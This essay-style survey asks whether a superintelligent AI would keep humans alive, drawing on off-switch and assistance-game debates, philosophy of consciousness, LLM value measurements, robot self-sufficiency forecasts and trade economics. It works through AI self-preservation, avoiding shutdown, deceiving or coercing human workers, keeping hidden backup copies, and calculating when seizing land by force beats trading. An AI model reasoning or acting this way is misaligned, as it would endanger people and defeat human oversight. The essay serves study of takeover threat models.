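Yudkowsky and Russell debated the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and has learned to respect human preferences only on the trivial matter of the paperclips' colour. It needs people until it knows their favourite colour. Once they tell it the colour is red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

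Russell thought the example was unfair. His AI would start with weak assumptions and narrow them gradually, and as long as it could learn more, it would act cautiously and ask permission. It could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had ruled out every other possibility from the start. He added that an AI whose idea of human preferences was off by 0.1 per cent would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

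Yudkowsky replied that an AI would stop asking once it expected more evidence to be worth less than what it would give up to get it, even if it was still uncertain. He also thought that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the AI's best guess far from what they value. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong idea of human preferences that nobody could correct.

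Russell had written in Scientific American that the machine might never achieve complete certainty. He may well be right, but some kinds of uncertainty give an AI no reason to consult anyone. At 99 per cent confidence in the earlier table, a perfect adviser adds only 0.1, and a short delay could lose more than that. The uncertainty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe would never disappear, but watching people wouldn't reduce it, so it gives an AI no reason to keep watching.

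A better argument for Russell's side is that preferences change. Someone who wants a quiet flat at thirty may want a house full of children at forty, and an AI that served them would have to keep learning what they want. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* cites psychologists who found that people can form a preference while being asked about it. The AI could not find such a preference in old records.

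This would give the AI a lasting reason to pay attention to people, though not necessarily to obey them. If it could predict how their preferences would change, it would need to ask less often. It might also influence those changes, for example by encouraging tastes that are easy to satisfy. Whether that counted as serving people would depend on whether its designers had told it that people's earlier or later preferences matter.

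An AI that stopped deferring to people would not always be dangerous. If it had correctly learned what people want, it would know that most of them want to go on living, and it would protect them even though it had nothing more to learn from them. If it had the wrong goal, as in the paperclip story, people's value as a source of information would protect them only until the AI had the answer.

### Errors in the AI's own model

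An AI that is still uncertain can be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In its main example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to people. In one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the AI calculates the bad outcome as +54.

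The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because both possible outcomes look better to it than the safe one. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5 per cent of the time. This reduces people's average payoff by 2.5, more than all the other cases together can add. An off switch doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey. It understands that people want it to stop, but by its faulty calculation, continuing is better for them.

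Carey then considers an AI that has to shut down when told to. People can now order the safe action first and shutdown afterwards, which is worth 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty AI will avoid the situation in which it would receive the order, if it can. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works perfectly.

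The theorems about deference do not apply here because they require the AI's beliefs about human preferences to be correct given the evidence. Carey thinks it is unrealistic to expect designers to get all of those beliefs right, when the purpose of an off switch is to deal with the errors they missed. He would rather rely on one small part of the program that designers could check thoroughly.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons an AI might not defer to people. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

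### What the argument assumes

All of this concerns an AI whose builders have already given it the goal of serving people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that their robot has this goal by design, and Russell makes it his first principle. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same assumption in its model of shutdown, where the robot's payoff is how well it satisfies human preferences.

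If the AI does have that goal, it has a reason to pay attention to far more people than an AI that only studies human behaviour. A sample of ten thousand people might be enough to estimate how often people give in to temptation, but an AI couldn't learn from it what one widow in Porto wants for her garden. Her wishes matter to the AI because it is trying to satisfy them, so it can't study someone more informative instead.

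An AI with a different goal has no such reason to defer. Suppose the action in the off-switch example produces ten paperclips, and the AI cares only about paperclips. If it acts at once, it gets ten. If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead 60 per cent of the time, so it gets six on average. The person's decision still shows whether the action would be good for people, but respecting it loses the AI an average of four paperclips. Making the AI less certain about human preferences wouldn't change this, because its goal doesn't depend on them. The proposal therefore depends on whether training can make an AI care about people at all, which is a separate question.

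The paperclip maker might still study what people want, to bargain with them or deceive them. It could use the same methods as Russell's AI and might understand the widow's wishes just as well. But it would have no reason to plant her garden unless it needed something from her.

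## Whether an AI would value conscious and bodily experience

An AI could know exactly what the widow in Porto wants for her garden without knowing what it is like to smell it. Many people feel that a mind that has never smelled, touched or suffered anything would need creatures that have. It might need them because they supply something it lacks, or it might value their experience in itself, even if they were of no use to it.

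### What Mary learns

In a 1982 paper, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television, she learns every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in the brain and what makes people call the sky blue. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew every physical fact, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

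Philosophers who think that all facts are physical have two main replies. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that Mary gains the ability to recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it, much as someone who has read every book about bicycles gains an ability by learning to ride. Others, including Brian Loar, think that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Similarly, someone can know that water boils at 100°C without knowing that H₂O does, though it is the same fact. Jackson later abandoned his conclusion.

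The preservation argument depends less on who is right than on whether what Mary lacked would help an AI do anything. In 1982, Jackson believed that the felt qualities of experience, which philosophers call qualia, have no effect on the physical world. If he was right, Mary could predict from inside her room what anyone would say or do on seeing a tomato, and learning what red is like would not improve her predictions. An AI that wanted paperclips, or knowledge of physics, would lose nothing by never having the experience.

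If Mary gains an ability, an AI can probably get the useful part of it another way. A camera and a program can pick out ripe tomatoes whether or not the machine experiences red.

A new way of knowing an old fact can be useful. A cook who knows that the white jar holds sodium chloride, but not that sodium chloride is salt, will leave the soup unsalted because he has two names for the same substance and his recipe uses the other one. But an AI that had only ever used the physical description of red would have no plans that depended on knowing red through experience.

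No real AI will know as much as Mary, and where science is incomplete, experience can be a shortcut. Someone who has had migraines can guess that a patient wants the curtains closed without knowing anything about neurons. An AI might therefore use people as measuring instruments. A tea taster may notice a fault that no sensor detects, and a patient's report of pain is still the main evidence that a painkiller works. But these reports would mostly matter to an AI that was making tea or medicine for people.

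Keeping people would not give an AI the missing knowledge of what experience is like. Mary would not learn what red is like from a sighted friend in the next room, because the friend's words, behaviour and brain scans are the sort of evidence she already had. If words and measurements can't convey what red is like, people can't pass it on to an AI, and if they can, the AI can store them without keeping people. The AI might try connecting itself to a living brain, but it isn't clear that anything except the brain would then see red.

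### What bodies know

Experience can also mean know-how, which often comes from having a body. A potter knows how hard to press on wet clay, even though she could not write it down. But her skill shows in whether the bowl stands or collapses, so a machine with force sensors could practise too, as AlphaGo Zero practised Go. Practising with clay is much slower, though, and a robot's mistakes may break something.

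Machines can also share what they learn. If a thousand robots each practise for ten hours, every one of them can have a copy of what they learned in all ten thousand hours, while a potter's apprentice has to start from the beginning. Until robots are good enough, an AI may rely on human hands, but that would be a reason to keep workers regardless of what they felt.

Some bodily knowledge is specific to human bodies, such as whether a shoe rubs or a chair hurts after three hours, but only an AI that makes shoes or chairs for people needs it.

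Some cognitive scientists go further and claim that thought itself depends on having a body, so a program without one can't fully understand words like "heavy" or "grasp". If they are right, a software-only intelligence understands less than it appears to. That would give it a good reason to acquire a body, but little reason to preserve human bodies.

### Turchin's list

Human consciousness might still do something that no sensor or robot can. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) collects suggestions of this kind for a future AI to read.

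One possible reason for an AI to value conscious experience comes from an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which a physical system settles into a definite state only when a conscious observer is involved. If the AI had no consciousness and killed everyone who did, the universe would stop settling into definite states, and many of the AI's goals might become meaningless. The human brain might also be a special kind of quantum computer, or qualia might be what makes a universe real rather than merely possible. Turchin adds that people claim to have souls, foresee the future and talk to spirits, and that an AI should keep some people alive to check these claims.

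He doesn't think these ideas are likely. He wants the AI to give them a probability of about 0.001, and declines to rate them higher himself. He thinks that probability is enough because the stakes are enormous and people would use very little of an AI's resources. This resembles Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance that God exists is supposed to make belief worthwhile.

However, small chances can also count against keeping people. Turchin cites a physics paper in which, as he reads it, conscious observation brings the end of the universe closer. Suppose an AI gives a probability of 0.0010 to the idea that people hold the universe together and 0.0009 to the idea that they endanger it. The case for keeping them then depends on a difference of one in ten thousand between two guesses, with almost no evidence for either.

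He answers that conscious observers have not destroyed the universe so far, so any harm they do must be slow, while losing the last of them might have a quick effect. But the universe lasted for billions of years before people existed, which is at least as good a reason to think it would survive without them. He does suggest that observers might somehow steer the past that leads to them, though he admits this idea is extreme.

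Most of these ideas would protect few people. Turchin argues that the AI would have to keep everyone because it can't tell which humans are conscious. He claims to be the only conscious person in his own universe. But if the AI thought each person had an independent 50 per cent chance of being conscious, the chance that none of twenty people was conscious would be less than one in a million. The AI would need to keep everyone only if it took seriously the idea that exactly one person is conscious and it couldn't find out who.

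His more sober suggestion is that an AI without qualia should keep some humans to study, since qualia might turn out to play a part in how people think. On the quantum computer, he concedes that although a young AI would not know whether human brains had unusual powers, a more mature one could investigate any mechanism it found and use it without humans.

### Whether an AI could supply its own consciousness

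The list assumes that the AI isn't conscious, and nobody knows whether that would be true. Functionalists believe that consciousness depends on how a system processes information. If they are right, a suitable program would be conscious, and an AI that wasn't conscious could write such a program. Others, such as John Searle, have held that consciousness depends on biology, and that simulating a mind no more produces consciousness than simulating a stomach digests food. In that case software would never be conscious, but an AI with a laboratory might still have access to conscious experience by growing nerve tissue or keeping mice.

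Human consciousness would be irreplaceable only if it depended on something that an AI could neither program nor grow. That would be surprising, because people have millions of conscious children every year without knowing how consciousness arises.

An AI would have trouble checking whether it had succeeded, though. A program trained on human writing can talk about seeing red whether or not it sees anything, because that writing contains so many descriptions of it. Humans must at some point have started talking about their experience without copying anyone, so they are the best evidence an unconscious AI would have that consciousness exists. It might keep some of them to compare with the minds it built. This seems a better reason to keep humans than most of those on Turchin's list. But it applies only to an AI that wants to understand consciousness, and such an AI would not need to keep everyone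 for the comparison.

### The orthogonality thesis

If human experience is of little use to an AI, people would be safer if the AI valued that experience for its own sake. The main reason to doubt that intelligence alone would lead an AI to do so is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in a 2012 paper. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

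A chess program shows why this is plausible. The program looks ahead and scores each position. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will look just as far ahead for the fastest way to lose, with no change to its search procedure. Similarly, a planner good enough to run a country's hospitals could plan how to convert them into paperclips if its goal were to make as many paperclips as possible.

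The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely or that an AI will probably be indifferent to people. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, since a mouse, for example, can't have the goal of balancing a national budget.

Critics can fairly object that the chess program stores its scores separately, where a programmer can change them. Nobody writes a neural network's goals this way. They develop through the same training as its knowledge, and the two may be hard to separate. A model that learns from human writing what "cruel" means also learns that people use the word to condemn. If learning about people tends to produce some concern for them, very intelligent systems without that concern might be possible but rare. This doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, but it means that we can't determine a particular AI's goals from the thesis alone, without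 looking at how that AI was trained.

### Whether reason leads to concern

On the opposing view, a sufficiently rational mind would recognise that conscious lives matter, whatever its original goals. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that one person's good counts for no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have defended him more recently. A similar argument starts with someone in pain, who knows directly that his pain is bad. If the only reason he can find that it matters is that it hurts, he has to admit that other people's pain matters too.

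Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows all the facts and plans well, yet he seems irrational. If his indifference to pain on Tuesdays is irrational, perhaps an AI's indifference to people would be too.

But Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, and a mind could lack rationality in this richer sense and still be very good at getting what it wants. Parfit's man might be very skilled at scheduling his agony for Tuesdays. Recognising that something is bad for someone is also different from caring about it. A torturer inflicts pain because he understands that it is bad for his victim.

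The argument from pain also starts from something the thinker has felt. An AI with no phenomenal consciousness would have no pain of its own to generalise from. What Mary lacked may matter most here, because an AI might need it to see why it shouldn't use people as raw material for paperclips, even if it wouldn't help the AI make them.

Even an AI that valued conscious lives might not preserve human lives. If it wanted as much happiness as possible and could run a thousand happy artificial minds on the energy that one person uses, it would have a reason to replace us. People would be safe only if the AI also cared about the individuals who already exist.

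### What current models seem to value

AI developers don't rely on reason alone to make a system care about people. Language models learn from human writing, and most of the people who wrote it presumably thought that human lives mattered. Developers then train the models to be helpful and avoid harm. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the values that result.

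They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times.

They also swapped the order of the options, because a model with no clear preference often favours one answer letter. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose whichever came first when the options were a car and $3,000, which the researchers treat as indifference. It chose $10,000 over the car in either order, and the car over $1,000.

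They then looked for a set of values that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the value of each outcome varies around an average m with variance v, and the probability of preferring x to y is

Φ((m_x − m_y) / √(v_x + v_y)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the AI should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

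Larger language models gave answers that fitted such a model well, and better than those of smaller ones, whereas random answers would not fit it. The largest models' preferences were circular (x over y, y over z and z over x) less than 1 per cent of the time. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

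To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b to the value of N units of something. Suppose a is 1 for the lives of two groups, and b is 2.3 higher for the first. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, one life in the first group counts for as much as ten in the second. If the difference in b were half as large, one life would count for only about three. A modest change in the measured values can therefore change the exchange rate a lot.

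By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When the researchers compared years of healthy life for different individuals, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans.

The details make the second result less alarming, because the ranking seems to reflect reputation at least as much as solidarity among AIs. In the researchers' chart, another AI agent ranks below the middle-class American and most of the famous people listed, but above Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin. The activist Malala Yousafzai ranks above GPT-4o itself.

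### Changing the question

Later tests suggest that the exchange rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Utility Engineering* gave the models no option to rate two outcomes as equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently rated human lives as equal when it could choose a neutral answer. A forced choice can reveal a slight preference that a neutral option would hide, but that is very different from a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one.

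One reader reran part of the experiment with the published code, rewording the questions so that each option stated who would die as well as who would live. The exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from about 6:1 to less than 2:1. The same reader found that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, valued healthy years for "you" much less when the question added that "you" were an AI assistant. Some of the apparent selfishness may therefore come from the model answering as a human writer would.

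The paper's first author replied that letting the models reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one. He still thought the models had values in a meaningful sense, but agreed that no single set of values explained all their answers.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But about 61 per cent of outcomes moved up or down significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was about two and a half times the lowest.

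Human life and self-preservation were among the less stable subjects. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for deaths in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. This ranking is hard to interpret because someone might want to prevent self-modification either to protect an AI's values or to protect people from an AI that rewrites itself.

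Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, while Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude, the most capable of their five models, was the most sensitive to context. Both could be right, because a capable model may be consistent within each task and also better at adjusting to what the task seems to call for. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to determine whether the context changed the models' preferences or only their guesses about what the user expected.

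*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) examines regard for human experience more directly. Language models decided whether a person or an AI should do a task, given how accurate each would be and how much the person would enjoy it. Most models, like the 40 human participants, gave up some accuracy so that people could do work they liked. But the weight they gave to enjoyment differed widely, even between models from the same family. The models also gave up nothing of their own by favoring enjoyment, since the only loss was in how well somebody's task got done.

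### From answers to actions

Most of these experiments record a model's stated preferences, which may not match what it would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made twenty models carry out the tasks they chose. The models all had similar preferences among questions and kinds of work, and many of these preferences were hard to explain by what developers had trained the models to do. This is better evidence that models have preferences of some kind, but the tasks did not make them choose between people's lives and their own power.

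A more capable system would also be able to predict which answer people hoped to hear. Suppose a researcher thinks a system is equally likely to care about people or merely to give the answer they want. A system that cares would say it prefers saving a life to gaining computing power 99 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't would say so 95 per cent of the time. After one such answer, the researcher should be only 51 per cent sure that the system cares. Asking again would add little, because a system that gives the answer people want will probably give it again.

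If the system chose the computing power instead, the researcher's confidence that it cared should fall to about 17 per cent. A bad answer is therefore much more informative than a good one, but only if the question was clear. The rewording experiment shows that this is not easy to ensure.

Current models' answers show that training on human writing can produce systems that usually rank saving lives above making money. Even slight regard for people might be enough for an AI to protect them if doing so took few of its resources. But further training may remove that regard. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias decreased, including in situations not in the training data. They meant the method to correct bad values, but a developer could also use it to weaken good ones, or weaken them by accident while training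 a system for something else.

Some future AI systems might not start by learning from human writing. If David Silver succeeds in building a superintelligence without a language model, it will lack the training on books and conversations that led current models to say that human lives matter.

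## Dependence on human work and the gains from trade

An AI that didn't care about people might still have to keep some of them alive to run its power stations. Software runs on chips, which need electricity and cooling and eventually wear out. People mine the pure quartz that becomes silicon wafers, run the factories that etch circuits onto them, and repair power lines after storms. An AI could depend on this work without finding people interesting or learning anything from them, so even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a reason to keep these workers alive.

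### Self-sufficient AI

A self-sufficient AI would be a set of AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand itself without human labour. Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed this as a milestone for forecasters in *Self-sufficient AI*, published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her test is whether the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair their machines, build new chips and power stations, and find new materials when the old ones ran out, so running for a few months on stored fuel wouldn't count. This is roughly what Butler meant by machines with reproductive organs of their own.

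AIs that killed everyone before they could do without human workers would destroy themselves too. This is a stronger reason to keep people alive than the argument from mistakes, because an AI can pursue nearly any goal better if it keeps running, and nothing can fully replace the workers yet. But it also gives an AI a reason to develop a replacement. Cotra adds that an AI might trick or force people into building what it needed, and might even control the world while people still did some of its physical work.

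She thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. In an exchange in Asterisk magazine, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years. His median forecast was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never arrive.

### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

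Lee's caution comes partly from reporting on simpler robots. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots delivered lunches at George Mason University at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects they needed too much human help and repair for such a low-margin business.

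He expects humanoid robots to be harder. Picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, and human hands are full of touch sensors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argues that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Brooks also criticises companies for training robots on videos of human hands, which don't record force or touch. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest, but his objection is specific enough that a rival could disprove it by building a better hand.

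Cotra thinks the robots' minds are a bigger problem than their bodies. If she is right, better software could make existing bodies much more useful. Lee agrees that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, though people might first have to redesign the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs.

He worries more about repairs. Suppose factories make ten million robots a year. If each lasts five years, about fifty million will eventually be at work. If each robot's elbow motor wears out after a week and nobody can fix it, fewer than 200,000 will be at work at any one time. A forecast based only on production would not capture this difference.

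Skilled workers also have tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines the semiconductor industry's whole workforce disappearing while its machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

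A technician may know the right setting because somebody once ruined a batch of chips with the wrong one. An AI could benefit from that mistake, but it would need the technician only until it had recorded the setting.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip production is profitable and too slow to meet demand. She also expects AI to become better at learning unfamiliar jobs, doing them badly at first and improving by trial and error. If its chips lasted five years, though, it would have to learn to make more within that time or lose the computers it was using to learn.

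Cotra's forecast also includes a possible route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligence might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Robot sales are very weak evidence of how likely this route is.

### Robots at work in 2026

Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025, according to an IDC estimate reported in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). About 30 per cent went into real-world work, up from 16 per cent the year before. Most of the rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data.

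Robot output could grow much further. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, looked for parts that might run short. The tightest limit they found was on precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supplies would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots became useful enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could plausibly reach five to ten million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière assume people run the factories, and estimate that making ten million a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers.

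Humanoid robots at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings load parts with a success rate above 98 per cent, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They take 35 to 40 seconds for each part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. At 40 seconds, a robot working around the clock could load 2,160 parts a day, more than the 1,920 a person could load in eight hours without a break. But a 2 per cent failure rate would mean about 43 failures a day, which somebody would have to deal with. After a year, the robots had run for only about 1,000 hours. City News Service expects welding, painting and fitting cables in car factories to remain beyond humanoids for at least eight years.

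Robots often have trouble recovering when something goes wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *LIBERO-RECOVER* that the best models score almost 100 per cent on a standard test of handling objects, but under ideal conditions. They turned real failures from such models into more than 2,000 situations for testing recovery. A robot wouldn't be much use for repairs if it could neither tighten a screw nor plug in a charger. *X2Real* (2026), which tests robot-control models in simulation, reports success rates often close to zero on these two tasks, though the models completed some of the steps.

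Purpose-built systems do better. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes robotic arms that already plug memory cards into servers at a Shanghai factory, and a demonstration of a robot inserting optical modules in AI data centres. These are some of the jobs an AI would need done to maintain itself, but the examples support Lee's expectation that specialised machines will do most of the work and people will do the rest.

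The evidence on software is more favourable to Cotra. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that OpenAI's Astra, a model not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. The best robot hands now match human ones in dexterity, but not in sensitivity. One robotics founder quoted there expects a robot to assemble copies of itself in less than two years, though people or machines would still have to make the parts.

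### A workforce with earpieces

An AI could stop needing human expertise well before it stops needing human physical labor. Cotra and Lee discuss an arrangement in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what the AI tells them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

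Cotra suggests that an advanced AI might need only a thousand people if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. For example, it might need one person at a mine in Chile and another somewhere else to crawl under a building and connect a cable. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

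Even fifty million people would be only about 0.6 per cent of humanity. Those people would have some bargaining power if they could jointly refuse to work. But the fewer workers an AI needs, the easier it would be to bribe or threaten enough of them, and Cotra thinks this would be a serious danger if the AI needed only a few thousand or a few hundred. The arrangement would also leave the workers little of the freedom that makes human mistakes informative.

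### People as a backup

In Sotala's 2012 LessWrong thread, a writer who had interviewed Vernor Vinge reported his suggestion that an AI might keep people for emergencies even if robots took over the remaining jobs. Vinge thought that people would rebuild the machines because it is in our nature, and that an AI would find it hard to remove every dependence on life anyway.

*Living with AGI* (funnyfranco, 2025) presents a later version in which a small population of caretakers could repair an AI's systems after a disaster. The AI would limit their numbers and keep them happy and obedient, since contented people are less likely to rebel.

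The best argument for a human backup is that people and computers fail for different reasons. Suppose an AI has three data centres, each with an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing in a disaster. The chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a shared software fault stops them all, a fourth centre running the same software would barely help. People might survive the fault and restart the machines.

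But a few thousand caretakers would be poorly equipped to do this after a serious collapse. If Lee is right that billions of people might need decades to restart the chip factories even with the machines intact, a small settlement could hardly rebuild them from ruins. Training people to be obedient might also make them worse at improvising, which an AI would want them to do in an emergency.

People who rebuilt the machines might not rebuild the same AI, since having been its caretakers could give them good reason to build something else. An AI whose goal was making paperclips would gain nothing from a new civilisation that had no interest in paperclips. It would do better to seal up a copy of itself with some robots and spare chips, and to have them run on independently written software so that one fault was less likely to stop everything. This backup might take more work to design than a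 village of caretakers, but would be much more likely to preserve the AI's goal.

The AI also has to consider what people might do before any disaster happens. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collapse that only people could repair, and a one-in-ten chance that they would then restore the AI. Keeping people around improves its chance of survival by one in ten thousand. If they are more likely than that to bring it down themselves, it would be safer without them. funnyfranco raises the same worry, concedes that an AI wouldn't truly need caretakers, and agrees with anyone who finds the essay weak.

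### How trade could help both sides

People could remain useful for a long time after they stop being necessary. A later post in Planned Obsolescence describes three stages for an industry. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep it running without people, and output may fall catastrophically. At "parity", losing the AIs would do more damage than losing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output, because their work would no longer be worth their food and the effort of dealing with them.

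The hopeful view of trade is that people could always find something worth selling to an AI. It relies on comparative advantage, an idea that economists associate with David Ricardo. Trade depends on how much of one good each side must give up to make another, such as how many meals an AI or a person must give up to make one machine part. This amount can differ between them even when one side is better at making everything.

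| | Parts in an hour | Meals in an hour | Cost of one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 500 | 2 parts |
| Person | 1 | 2 | Half a part |

If they trade at one part per meal, the person can spend an hour making two meals and exchange them for two parts, instead of making one part in that hour. The AI gives up two parts for the two meals, whereas making them itself would have taken the time it needs to make four parts. Any exchange rate between half a part and two parts per meal would leave both better off.

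With enough people, the AI could gain a lot from trade. To cook 500 meals an hour itself, it would have to spend all its time cooking and make no parts. If it got the meals from 250 people instead, it could make 1,000 parts, trade 500 of them for the meals and keep the other 500.

An AI doesn't eat, so people would have to be relatively good at making something else it wanted. Dealing with people would also have to take very little effort. The AI gains two parts from an hour of one person's work, but it can make two parts itself in 7.2 seconds. If explaining the job and checking the result took longer than that, the AI would do better not to trade.

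In *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at every task. One contributor to *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that even if AI does narrowly defined jobs better than people, it may not be a perfect substitute for them. Chess programs, for example, play better than people and cost less, but people still follow human champions. Those spectators are human, though, and an AI would not necessarily share their tastes.

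### When taking is worth more than trading

The calculation so far includes the person's hour but leaves out the land and energy that keep the person alive. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates the omission with an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules the person used on the video, it could make 500 videos.

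The same problem arises with parts and meals. Suppose the field and fuel that support one person could power a hundredth of the AI, enough to make 10 parts an hour. If the AI gains only 2 parts an hour by trading with the person, it would make more parts by taking the field and fuel. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but Ricardo's law did not guarantee that this would be more profitable than taking it.

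Much therefore depends on what limits the AI's growth. If it is short of chips and has plenty of energy, a person's field is not much use to it right away, and buying the person's work frees its chips for something else. If it is short of energy or land, the person is using something it needs. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* notes that Smith recognises this exception, and adds that even if there were always some job a person could do, the jobs might change too quickly for people to learn them. The shortage could also change, since an AI that is short of chips this year might build enough factories that it later runs short of electricity.

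People could lose out even if nobody took anything by force. In the example, the AI would never pay more than two parts for a meal, so a person who makes two meals an hour can earn at most four parts. If the AI would pay 10 parts an hour to use the field, the person can't afford to rent it. The person is still relatively better at cooking, but has nowhere to grow food and can't buy enough. Britain's working horses had the same problem when tractors arrived.

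### Property and the cost of a fight

The result would be different if the person owned the field and the law protected that ownership, because the AI would have to pay the person the 10 parts an hour. Even if each meal cost two parts, that would buy five meals, compared with the two the person could have made by working. People with land or shares could therefore live well after their labour had lost its value, as long as they still had somewhere to live. *On comparative advantage and AGI* asks how people who own no capital would survive. This is a harder problem because they would have only their labour to sell. They would need a share of what others own, through taxes or some other arrangement.

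All of this assumes that the AI obeys the law. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that a superintelligence doesn't need to trade with people for something it can force them to do. Another commenter, in *Comparative advantage and AI*, thinks killing people or taking their resources would probably take less time and effort than getting useful mental work out of them.

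*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) disputes the assumption that the powerful have no reason to negotiate when they can steal. People, unlike ants, can understand a contract and keep their side of it. They can also fight back, burn their crops or sabotage a power station, which may make stealing from them less worthwhile.

Suppose that seizing some land would be worth 100 to an AI, but the fighting would destroy 20 of that, and defeat would leave the AI 500 worse off. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, seizure is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 500 = 22 on average. If peaceful trade is worth 30, the AI should trade. With a 95 per cent chance, seizure is worth 51 and the AI should attack. Seizure becomes the better choice above about 91 per cent, so people in this example would be safe only while they had at least about a 9 per cent chance of defeating the AI.

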